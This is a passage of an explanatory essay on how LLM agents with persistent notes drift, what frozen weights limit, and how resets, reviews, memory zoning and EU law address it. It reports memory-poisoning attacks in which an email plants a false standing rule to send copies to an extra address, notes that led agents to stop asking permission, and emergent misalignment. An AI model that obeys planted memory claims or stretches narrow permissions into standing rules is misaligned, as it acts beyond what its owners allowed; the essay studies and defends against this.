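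A shared store helps only if agents use it. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents the same eight mathematical functions to predict. Each agent could test only eight points per function, so a group that shared its results could have results for up to 40. The agents had a message board but no instruction to use it.

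Of 13 models, only three clearly benefited. Google's Argon 4 gained the most, rising from 0.629 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three of the four Anthropic models posted nothing. In further tests, the models that did share posted more when their tasks overlapped more and least when they could test the most points themselves, as theories of human social learning predict. The experiment covers only one generation, so it shows models pooling knowledge but can't show them accumulating it across generations.

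### A society that writes things down

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation with many generations. Twenty agents, all using the same frozen 32-billion-parameter model, lived on a grid where they had to find food. They could talk, share or steal energy, have offspring and leave texts for others to read and edit. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, so only the texts could carry detailed knowledge far into the future. (Offspring also inherited slightly altered personality traits.)

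The researchers ran eight conditions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

| Condition | Difference from the main condition | Steps the population lasted | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Unreadable texts | Agents couldn't see saved texts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No motivation | The prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
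| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | The prompt encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

In the main condition, agents repeatedly extended one another's texts. Early greetings and proposals to collaborate led to a plan for sharing energy, then to a formal protocol that drew on other agents' maps of food. Norms changed too. Late in one run, an agent wrote a text ordering everyone to report to a command hub, and within about 100 steps agents were calling for independence in other texts. With the creative prompt, agents wrote a lot but neglected to eat or reproduce, so the population soon died out.

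*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when populations survive, agents are moderately motivated and have a manageable amount to read, and saved texts remain accessible. The evidence that the texts grew more elaborate is fairly good, although a language model judged which text descended from which. There is only weak evidence that they improved anything. Populations lasted longest when no agents could read the texts, so inheriting texts doesn't seem to have helped them survive.

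The comparison between scarcity and abundance is also uncertain. The longest lines of descent averaged 175 texts in the main condition and 102 with abundant food, but the main populations lasted four times as long. Per step, the lines grew faster with abundant food.

The model's training still seemed to influence these societies. Agents could argue about who should be in charge, but they shared energy in every condition and rarely attacked one another, which *TerraLingua* attributes to training that favours cooperation.

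### Where the comparison breaks down

Agents go through generations much faster than people. Tasmania's 10,000 years of isolation spanned about 400 human generations, while an agent that starts a new episode every hour reaches 400 in 17 days. A great deal could change over 400 generations in either case, because both people and agents pass on what individuals learn. Faster generations also speed up distortion, and Liu's chains suggest that a lineage gains little from extra generations if each one discards the previous one's evidence.

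Files are also much easier to preserve, and to destroy, than human traditions. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* notes that small populations can lose complex technology by chance, such as when the few people who know it die. A backup prevents that. An owner can also delete an agent's whole culture in seconds or restore last month's version. Governments have burned books and banned languages, but none could return a people to the beliefs it held a month earlier. However, the owner can't delete or restore copies in other people's folders.

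The most important difference is that a human brain keeps changing while its genome stays fixed. A child who learns to make nets changes the connections in her brain, and eventually she can make one without instructions. An agent with frozen weights has to read the instructions again in every new episode, along with whatever else it needs to know. In that respect its weights are more like the brain of an adult who can no longer form lasting memories.

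How much this matters depends on how well the model uses a long context. In *TerraLingua*, populations were shorter-lived when agents were given more history, but the agents ran on a fairly small and now old model. Liu's newer models used the complete record of up to seven earlier lives well, but each life was a short game, and seven of them contain very little compared with what a person absorbs while growing up.

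Weights also contain far more culture than a genome does. A model trained on human writing can explain how to make a net before its first episode, while no gene describes how to make one. Agents can therefore build on this knowledge without storing it in their files. Human history is therefore an uncertain guide to how much those files will add, because people had to learn or invent nearly everything that separates a modern city from a Stone Age camp, and a model already has much of that knowledge in its weights.

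## What does freezing the weights still limit?

Someone who calls frozen weights a safeguard could mean that the weights stay constant, that the agent can reach only certain behaviours whatever its files contain, or that its behaviour will drift more slowly. The first claim is true by definition. The other two depend on how far text can change a fixed model's behaviour, and either could be false.

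### Can the right prompt make a fixed model do anything?

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program in a tiny language, with instructions to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction or stop. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and records each step in its output, so it can work out from its own text what is on the tape.

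But Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights by hand, and they assumed exact arithmetic and no limit on output length. Their proof shows that a model with fixed weights can be prompted to compute any computable function, but not that training produces such a model.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a result of this kind can depend very little on what a model has learned. Its network has one attention layer and random, untrained weights, yet the right prompt makes it approximate any function in a broad class. The prompt is "soft", meaning that it consists of freely chosen vectors instead of words. Each vector in effect stores an example and its answer, and the network responds to a query by averaging the stored answers, with more weight on the examples nearest the query. An agent's notes can't work this way,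 because text can supply only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reached a more restrictive conclusion about models that already have their weights. In an attention layer, each token divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. Suppose someone adds a one-position prefix, and token i gives it a share p_i. The share that token i gives to an earlier token j then changes from A_ij to

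A′_ij = A_ij × (1 − p_i)

If a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, a prefix that takes half of the total reduces those shares to 30% and 10%, but the ratio stays three to one. Training can change the ratio because it changes the weights that determine the shares.

Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Further training got it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix they could find scored 0% on that task. They then trained a model on four tasks (sorting either way, adding one and adding two) without specifying which task each example required. A prefix could select any of the four, with accuracies of 90% to 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.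 But a prefix couldn't make the model replace each number with a count of how often it appeared (1% accuracy).

These prefixes were vectors inserted at every layer, which can do anything that a text prompt of the same length can do. Still, the strict result covers only one attention layer. In a deeper network, a prefix changes what one layer passes to the next, and so can alter attention there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models significantly, and more so when they were longer, although the models still performed badly. (Part of this disagreement may be about words, since Petrov and colleagues' formula also lets a prefix take attention away from everything else.)

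The larger difference between these experiments and a deployed model is how much the model has already learned. A model trained on much of the internet has many more skills to combine than a transformer that has learned four tasks, so prompts will be able to get it to do far more of what an owner wants.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that ordinary text prompts have limits at both extremes of length. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes how well the model predicts the answer on average. When it is much longer than the query and the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to different queries. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

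Short prompts are limited partly because there are far fewer 100-token prompts than 200-token answers, so no model can produce every possible answer from a short prompt. But hardly any of those answers would be useful, because most are gibberish. Averaging over the whole answer also misses what may matter most for safety, since one word in a long reply can determine whether the invoice agent archives a file or deletes it. The theorems show that the effects appear at some length for each transformer, but not whether any real agent reaches that length.

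Yu and colleagues point out that the limits they report don't contradict the proof by Qiu and colleagues, because the transformer in that proof was specially built. For the same reason, neither result settles what a particular deployed model can do.

### Two megabytes against fifty-four gigabytes

A prompt holds very little information compared with a model. If a vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, choosing one of them takes 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072. A context window of a million tokens can therefore hold at most 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, roughly 25,000 times as much. (Real text holds much less than 17 bits per token, because most sequences of tokens make no sense.)

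This small channel can still change behaviour a great deal, because a prompt only has to select a behaviour that the weights already make possible. The prompts "Ask before deleting" and "Delete without asking" differ by very little information, and the model can already do both. Petrov and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B, an early open model, produced 24,426 different completions from its 32,000 possible one-token prompts, each worth about 15 bits.

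Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain this selection with coins. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. An ideal predictor that has seen k heads in n flips puts the chance of another at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

After a prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips, the predictor puts the probability of heads at 21/102, or about 0.21. It then behaves almost as if it had been built for a coin with a 20% chance of heads, even though its weights haven't changed.

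But no ordinary prompt prepares the predictor for a next coin that is equally likely to have either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A hundred flips with 50 heads would only make it predict as if the coin were fair. Changing the weights can work here. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting works best for a single task that training covered, and may fail for mixtures of tasks or for substantially new ones. They concede that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model.

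Tools and files remove much of this limit. The context window restricts how much an agent can read at one step, but the agent can keep files far larger than the model itself, search them, and load a few pages at a time. It can also use programs to do some of the work. The one-layer transformer could never learn from a prefix to sort in descending order, but an agent can save a one-line script that does it perfectly.

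The frozen model still has to select the right file, interpret it and detect when a script returns nonsense. For example, a small model wrote useful document skills that it couldn't carry out itself.

### Writing an experience down or training on it

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared storing the same experience in a file and in the weights, using a stream of 200 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to work out a hidden rule that turned one grid of coloured squares into another. Each of the 25 rules appeared eight times, with a new grid each time. Each wrong answer or request for a worked example used one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing the puzzle used all 16.

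After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent and tested it on new grids with the old rules, then on 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They compared its spending with that of the same set-up with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (spending when wiped − spending with memory) / spending when wiped

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the agent kept | Saved on old rules | Saved on new rules |
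|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Worked examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| One tested program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% |

To train the weights, the researchers let Qwen play in an agent scaffold and had the stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, show what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. They then adjusted a small add-on to Qwen's weights to imitate those replies. For comparison, the row with GLM's notes shows the results when the same teacher passed on what it knew as text. The notes helped with rules that returned but not with new ones.

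Some of the gain from training came from learning to use the scaffold. The untrained Qwen solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles in a bare loop but only 18 in the scaffold. Expert guidance in the prompt raised its scores there to 22–33, while training raised them to 47–52. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the puzzles as well.

The poor result for Qwen's own notes reflects what agents choose to store more than the limits of frozen weights. OpenClaw, which ran a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, promoted no memories during the stream. When the researchers told it and two other scaffolds to write, test and reuse a program for each rule, the three scaffolds saved 62% to 72% on old rules.

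Nothing the agents stored measurably helped on new rules. The puzzles share a set of 160 building blocks, so a library of those might have helped, but no agent built one. This is good evidence that training can teach a general skill that notes did not pass on, though it comes from one small model on the easiest set of puzzles. The training also needed a stronger teacher, and the researchers' attempts to train Qwen without one failed.

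Other studies find that frozen models do improve with memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 turned feedback from each episode into written rules. Their success rates rose from trial to trial, while the same models without the memory stayed flat. Each model also did better with the other's rules than with none. These gains are compatible with the puzzle results if the rules mainly help when similar requests recur, which is the case the paper addresses.

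*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed agents that kept scripts and notes while playing games with undisclosed rules. Seven deliberately varied runs cleared between 34 and all 183 levels. A frozen model can evidently do very well in unfamiliar games, although the runs don't isolate how much the memory contributed. When the game changed, the agents stored their knowledge separately and didn't reconcile it, and outdated notes sometimes made them worse at the next game.

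*ArcMemo* (2025) provides weaker evidence. Updating its memory during a test on similar puzzles raised the official score from 67.67 to 70.00 when the model had two retries, but lowered it slightly when it had none. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

A February position paper on agentic evolution, *Position* (2026), argues that notes bring diminishing returns as unverified text piles up. It also calls weight updates opaque and liable to make a model forget other things. Its example is an agent that computes response times from server logs and breaks when a software update renames a field. Retraining the whole model to fix this would be excessive, and a note about the failure would leave the agent to work out the fix again each time. The paper proposes that the agent write a new parser, test it and keep it only if it passes.

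That remedy leaves the weights unchanged, so the paper's criticism is mainly of loose text. The paper supports this criticism with an argument, not a measurement, but the puzzle results on old rules are consistent with it, since tested programs did far better there than notes.

### Does training spread further than a prompt?

Bad habits can carry over to new tasks, just as useful skills can. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. The effect depended on the apparent motive for the insecure code, and didn't appear when the training data gave a harmless reason, such as a lesson on security.

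Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In earlier experiments, researchers trained models on harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure, and the models then took on that person's character when they answered unrelated questions about ethics or daily life. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on LessWrong, reports that putting examples in the prompt can also cause such a shift, but that this failed with three of the datasets from those experiments, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

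Training seems to spread a narrow lesson to other behavior more reliably than a prompt does, but a lesson kept out of the weights can still spread. For example, SE-Agent's notes on fixing bugs came with a large drop in how often it refused to write malware.

### Does freezing slow drift?

With frozen weights, an agent's drift after n episodes depends only on how its inputs have changed. For a task x, and leaving the scaffold code aside, it is

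drift = distance between π_θ([x; M_n(x)]) and π_θ([x; M_0(x)])

If the retrieved text is the same as it was at the start, the drift is exactly zero, however long the agent has been running. This isn't true of an agent whose weights change, since it could answer the same prompt differently in June and in December.

But the formula doesn't limit how much the distance can grow in one step. One note about a small chore made Sonnet 4.6 stop asking permission in most tests. Files are also quicker to change than weights, so an owner who freezes the weights but leaves the files editable has blocked only the slower way to change the agent.

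Freezing the weights may also slow drift by holding the model's defaults in place. Agents that lose their persona text tend to revert to the identity the model acquired in training, and stories that models repeatedly rewrite converge on the same few forms. These defaults could shift if the weights were changing too. But freezing also preserves bad defaults, such as a tendency to turn small permissions into standing rules.

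No experiment described here answers this question. A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same months of work, let one write notes and train the other on records of its work, and then ask both about subjects the work didn't cover. Lenton and colleagues used a similar design, but they measured skill at puzzles, not caution or values.

### What a fixed component is worth

Frozen weights are useful to anyone who has to check the agent because they never change, even if freezing them does little to limit the agent's reach or drift.

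**Testing the model once.** Results about the frozen model stay valid for every agent that uses it, but they don't cover the agent's scaffold or files. The scaffold reduced the number of puzzles Qwen solved from 31 to 18 before the agent had any memory. Memory makes exhaustive testing impractical, because an agent that may or may not have each of 20 notes can be in about a million different states (2^20).

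Testing one particular state takes much less work, provided the state doesn't change. Estimating an agent's success rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 180 randomly chosen tasks if nobody wrote the prompt with those tasks in view. If an optimiser may pick any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens after seeing the results, Yu and colleagues' general guarantee requires about 9.5 million tasks for the same precision. This is a worst-case bound and real searches need far fewer, but tests become much less informative when an agent edits its files in response to them.

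**People can read changes made outside the weights.** Lenton and colleagues could read what each scaffold had stored and trace its failures to particular steps, such as never promoting a memory, but they could only infer from scores what training had taught Qwen. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* also relies on readable changes, since its method requires only the agent's files and no access to the model.

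However, the text may be too long to read. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and code takes longer to check than prose. A reader may also understand every line and still miss its effect, as with permission notes that looked suitably narrow but led agents to act without asking. Automated tests can do some of the checking. But in the system *Position* proposes, the tests are part of the same editable state as the tools they check, so someone has to protect the tests too.

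If an owner deletes a note and nothing else has absorbed it, the next prompt is the same as if the note had never existed, and so is the range of likely answers. Lessons trained into the weights can't be deleted this way. Lenton and colleagues also trained one set of weights on the work of two or four users at once, which improved its results on new puzzles. If one of those users later wanted her data removed, the weights would contain no separate file of hers to delete. Deleting a note can still be incomplete outside the model, because copies may remain on other machines and other notes may contain conclusions drawn from it.

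These benefits also last only until somebody trains the next model. Agents write code, documentation and forum posts, and people publish instruction files in public repositories. AI companies may collect all of this as training data. Some researchers want to train what agents learn into the weights deliberately. Lenton and colleagues hope scaffolds will stay thin and continually distil what they gather into the weights, and they cite a 2026 method by Kansal and colleagues that already trains an agent's written reflections into an add-on to its model.

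Suppose thousands of owners publish instruction files that include "Don't ask about routine clean-ups". While the weights are frozen, the line affects only agents that load it, and each owner can delete it. If a developer trains the next model on those files, agents built on that model may be a little less likely to ask, even if they have never loaded the line. Betley and colleagues' findings suggest the effects might also reach beyond clean-ups. Once the new model's weights are frozen, deleting the line from every file would not remove what the model had learned from it.

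## How well do resets, short-lived instances and approved prompts limit drift?

Owners who find a bad rule in an agent's files can delete it, wipe the memory, or restore an earlier version. They can also try to prevent the problem by starting a new instance for every task, locking the instruction files, or reviewing each change before the agent saves it. Each of these measures covers only some of the places where such a rule can persist.

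| Measure | What it covers | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the memory store | Notes | Instruction files, learned skills, transcripts and scaffold code |
| Ending each instance after one task | Everything on its own disk, if the disk goes too | Anything the instance wrote elsewhere |
| Read-only or signed prompts | Instruction files, and skills if the signature includes them | Notes and past episodes |
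| Review before saving | Any note, instruction or skill that reaches the reviewer | Transcripts, which the scaffold records automatically |
| Rollback with an audit log | Any file with a version history | Other files, and actions the agent has already taken |

In OpenClaw, emptying the notes would leave AGENTS.md unchanged. Restoring the whole workspace from git would revert AGENTS.md but not the transcripts and learned skills, which OpenClaw stores elsewhere. A digital signature lets the scaffold reject an instruction file that differs from the approved one, but the approved text can still produce different behaviour with new notes or a new model.

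Anthropic's managed memory stores combine several of these measures. An organisation can give all its agents read-only access to one store and let them write only to a separate store for each user. The service logs which agent and session made each change, and developers can restore an earlier version or redact content from the history.

Suppose the accountancy firm keeps its approved rules in a shared read-only store and gives each client's agent its own writable one. On Tuesday, one agent shortens a client's preference to "No morning calls." The firm finds the session in the log and restores Monday's version. The other clients' agents never saw the line, because this agent couldn't write to the shared store. But the rollback also discards anything useful the agent saved after Monday, and it can't undo the agent's refusal of calls it has already declined.

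### How much drift can build up?

Suppose each episode raises the rate at which an agent acts without asking by an average of 0.5 percentage points. If the owner resets all of its saved state every k episodes, the expected drift just before a reset is

0.5 × k

A reset every 20 episodes therefore caps expected drift at 10 points. Without resets, it would reach 50 points after 100 episodes.

But the cap applies to the average, and drift may come in jumps, like the rise of about 80 points that a single note caused in Sonnet 4.6. If each episode has one chance in 160 of producing a note that bad, the average rise is still about 0.5 points per episode (80/160). After 20 episodes, though, about 88% of agents haven't changed, while 12% have moved by 80 points. Resets limit how long such a note lasts, but they don't reduce the harm it does before then.

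Reviewers who compare each version only with the last one they approved can let small changes add up to a large one. If they accept a change of up to 2 points each time, 20 reviews can allow a total change of 40 points without breaking the rule. To prevent this, they have to compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the version that passed the original safety tests. A second 2-point step in the same direction would then count as 4 points, and they would reject it.

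In practice, reviewers would also have to detect the step. If the original agent acts without asking in 10% of tests, they need about 3,800 test tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 tasks per version, they would probably miss all 20 small steps if they tested each one separately. If they compared each version with a fixed baseline instead, they would probably notice once the total rise reached about 15 points, which still limits drift, but much more loosely than a 2-point limit.

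Sometimes the owner will want the agent to change, for instance to ask less often about routine work. Someone then has to approve a new baseline and should test it as thoroughly as the first.

### Checking every change of state

An agent can still drift between scheduled resets and reviews. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey that draws on 683 papers, proposes checking safety whenever an agent's saved state changes and again when the agent uses what it saved.

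One reason is that a text can gain influence without changing. The survey's example is the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". This is an unverified claim on a web page, but it becomes a preference in long-term memory. It can affect many later tasks in a workflow rule, and could lead to purchases in a template for tool calls. A check of the wording alone would give the same result in all four places.

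The survey therefore separates permission to store something from permission to act on it. The invoice agent could keep a supplier's email that says "always pay us the same day" as a record of the request without treating it as a rule about payments.

Turning evidence from one episode into a lasting rule is what the survey calls a promotion, and it sets four conditions for a safe one:

- The agent has authorisation for the new use.
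- Limits on the original, such as applying to only one client, still hold.
- The agent hasn't discarded evidence against the rule.
- An investigator can still trace the rule to its source.

A shortcut doesn't meet any of these conditions just by working. A note fails the second condition if it turns "no need to check with me", said about one chore, into a standing permission.

According to the survey, most research deals with blocking bad entries or bad actions. There is little evidence on whether repairs reach the rules and skills that an agent derived from a bad entry, or whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. Showing that a repair works is also harder than showing that an attack does, because a repair has to close every relevant route and an attacker needs only one. Summaries add to the difficulty by blending sources so that they can't be fully traced. The survey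 offers a way to analyse failures but doesn't measure how much drift its checks would prevent.

### Separating memory from authority

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that separates storage from authority in a similar way. Ma, Lin and colleagues first measured how much influence a stored line has by default. They added a convention to an OpenClaw agent's memory that its documents should include an extra section on risks. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. This fell to 4 of 30 when the memory also contained a policy against unrequested additions, and to none when the user's instruction overrode the convention.

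ZoneClaw divides memory into three zones. The policy zone is fixed, the trusted zone can guide actions, and the untrusted zone holds claims from outside. One process reads emails and web pages and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't take external actions. The processes that plan and carry out tasks never read the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper promotes a claim to the trusted zone only after checking it against the policy and the trusted zone's existing contents.

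In each test, an attacker planted a claim during one task, such as by sending an email that said there was a standing rule to send copies to an extra address. The agent then did an ordinary task in a new session. Across four models, the attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence. With ZoneClaw, it succeeded in 6, and the agent still completed the ordinary task in 458.

The agents still learned from outside sources. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planted claim stayed in the untrusted zone in 119 of 120 trials but never caused the harmful action. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted every harmless fact in all 30 trials. Two attacks designed with knowledge of ZoneClaw also failed in all 30 attempts.

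Ma and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows successful attacks out of 30.

| Version | Attack adds a hidden action | Attack substitutes a false source |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 | 25 |
| Full ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 |
| No difference in authority between zones | 21 | 18 |
| Zones, but every claim enters the trusted one | 15 | 19 |
| Gatekeeper doesn't cross-check claims | 2 | 3 |

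The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. Without cross-checking, 46 of the 60 planted claims entered the trusted zone, but the agent didn't act on most of them.

Screening entries as the agent saved them did much less. With a monitor of this kind, 82 of 120 attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, compared with 97 without any defence. (Ma and colleagues adapted the monitor from another project, so one built for this purpose might do better. They didn't test human reviewers.)

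All these tests involved hostile claims from outside, but drift can also begin with someone the agent should trust. A user who says "no need to check with me" is a legitimate source, so an overly broad note about that permission might well enter the trusted zone. Ma and colleagues didn't test this case. Their prototype also lacks stricter operating-system controls and enforces the zones by giving each process its own context and tools.

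### Safety tools that agents write and inherit

Persistent state can also improve safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether an agent's actions are safe. It keeps these guardrail tools in a library, merges new ones with older ones that cover similar risks, and has a separate AI agent audit them before reuse.

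On average, over 20% of the safety tools newly written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o had security flaws themselves, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o's connected-device tools. Auditing cut the share of risky tools from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% on finance tasks with GPT-4o. A language model judged which tools were flawed, so the true shares could be higher if the judge and the auditor tend to miss the same flaws.

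EVOLVE did better than four other defences in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. Its F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses dangers or raises false alarms, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. But inheritance seems to have contributed little to these scores. In one test, removing the step that retrieves and merges old tools lowered F1 only from 0.91 to 0.89, while restricting the system to a fixed list of risks lowered it to 0.64.

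A guardrail library needs the same protection as any other persistent state. A faulty tool that passes the audit can affect every later check that uses it, and a full reset would delete the good tools along with the faulty one.

### What survives a reset

If the invoice agent has learned to delete duplicates without asking, the habit could still come back in several ways after its owner restores the original workspace.

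| What remains | How the habit returns | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A script in a code repository | The agent runs it | Anyone with write access, though other copies may remain |
| A comment on a ticket | The agent reads it when someone reopens the task | Whoever runs the ticket system |
| A post on a shared board | The agent looks there for advice | Whoever runs the board |
| A skill that other agents have installed | Another agent shares it again | Each agent's owner |
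| A user's copy of the old prompt | The user pastes it back in | That user |

Short-lived instances have the same weakness. An instance that ends after one task can't drift for months, but a series of them can if each one reads what earlier ones wrote. Liu's chains of agents improved this way with notes of only 300 characters, and a ticket or code comment can hold much more.

How much drift an owner can remove by resetting agents depends on who controls the system they work in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In the third, agents work on the open internet with no central authority. A company can reset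 its own agents in all three settings, but it can reset all the other agents they have influenced only in the first.

Resets also don't cap drift if some changes survive them. Suppose an agent drifts 10 points between resets, 8 from its notes and 2 from scripts and tickets that the reset doesn't touch. Those 2 points accumulate, so after 20 resets the agent is 40 points from its approved version, even with an empty memory.

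To find such leaks, an owner could test a newly reset agent in an empty environment and then again with its usual repositories, tickets and boards. If the old behaviour appears only in the second test, something outside the agent's own files is bringing it back.

### Selection among approved prompts

Locking prompts prevents changes to their text, but people still choose which approved prompt to use. Suppose a company has approved two prompts, and half its agents start with each. Agents with prompt A ask before 90% of deletions, and agents with prompt B ask before 70%. Agents with prompt B process more invoices, so the ratio of B agents to A agents grows by half every quarter.

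After five quarters, the ratio is 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1. B's share has risen from 50% to 88%, and the average rate of asking has fallen from 80% to 72%. Every file still has a valid signature. In the Price equation, exact copying makes transmission bias zero, so the covariance term accounts for the whole change.

As long as A and B are the only approved prompts and agents keep behaving the same way with each, the average can't fall below 70%. But that limit can change when the company approves a new prompt, and the obvious candidate is a variation on the popular one. A safer policy is to approve a prompt only if it would be acceptable for every agent to use.

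### What forgetting costs

A reset deletes good lessons along with bad ones. Anthropic reports that agents at the Japanese company Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. The figure comes from the customer, and the product announcement that includes it doesn't describe the comparison. Controlled tests have also found gains from memory.

Resetting an agent can erase useful lessons, which it may then have to relearn by repeating its mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent learns to archive duplicates instead of deleting them only after it loses a file. If its owner resets it every 20 episodes, it could lose up to 50 files over 1,000 episodes, whereas without resets it might lose only one. The owner can avoid this by copying the archiving rule into the approved instructions before the reset, but then somebody has to decide which lessons to keep.

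Reviewing every change takes a lot of work. If 1,000 agents each save three notes a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each note, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 employees. Careful reading may also miss some problems, as with the notes about permissions. The firm could reserve human review for changes that give an agent more freedom to act and use automated checks for the rest.

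Resetting an agent's memory could also destroy evidence. If an agent deletes a client's file, an investigator will want to know which notes it had read and which session they came from. An owner can preserve that record by copying the old memory to an archive that the agent can't read before resetting the working version. Privacy may still require some deletion. If a client wants her medical appointments removed, the firm could delete the details but keep a record of when it did so and which entry it changed.

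### How EU law treats an agent that changes

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that change after release, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that most of the Act's other substantive obligations are also limited to high-risk systems. An ordinary invoice agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

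Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose (Schnurr, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment (*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026).

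The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording doesn't mention weights, so it seems to cover an agent that learns by editing its files.

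Suppose a bank's credit agent saves a note that seasonal workers often miss payments, and begins to reject more of their applications. If the provider anticipated notes like this in its documentation and set limits on their effects, and the effects stay within those limits, the exception probably applies. If the provider wrote only that the agent will improve with experience, it would have a much weaker case.

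The initial assessment is a fixed baseline, so a series of small unplanned changes isn't exempt from the rule just because each version is close to the one before. But Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define what the assessment covers. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, other than biometrics, providers also carry out the assessment without an outside body.

Changes to an AI system could affect its compliance even if its weights stay frozen. Schnurr's list of such changes includes agent scaffolding, new tools and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This could apply to a firm that clones a credit agent and rewrites its instructions.

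The rules fit general-purpose agents less well, because they usually have no initial assessment to serve as a baseline. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

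Connected systems are another difficulty. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system that scores patients' risk gets a planned update, which doesn't count as a substantial modification. Other systems that use its scores to set their alarms may then perform worse, although nobody has changed them. Updating a shared skill or memory store could have the same effect on the agents that use it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers unanticipated drift the hardest case. It recommends treating an agent's saved state as a versioned part of the system's architecture, because otherwise nobody can measure whether a modification is substantial. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a similar design for credit agents. The weights stay fixed, and each change around them has to pass a gate that tests and records it. The paper presents this as a design argument, not a legal opinion,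 and notes that US financial supervisors have no template for controlling changes to agents.

Providers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. A July 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has appeared.

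Systems put on the market before those dates are generally exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether an agent rewriting its own instructions counts as such a change. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.
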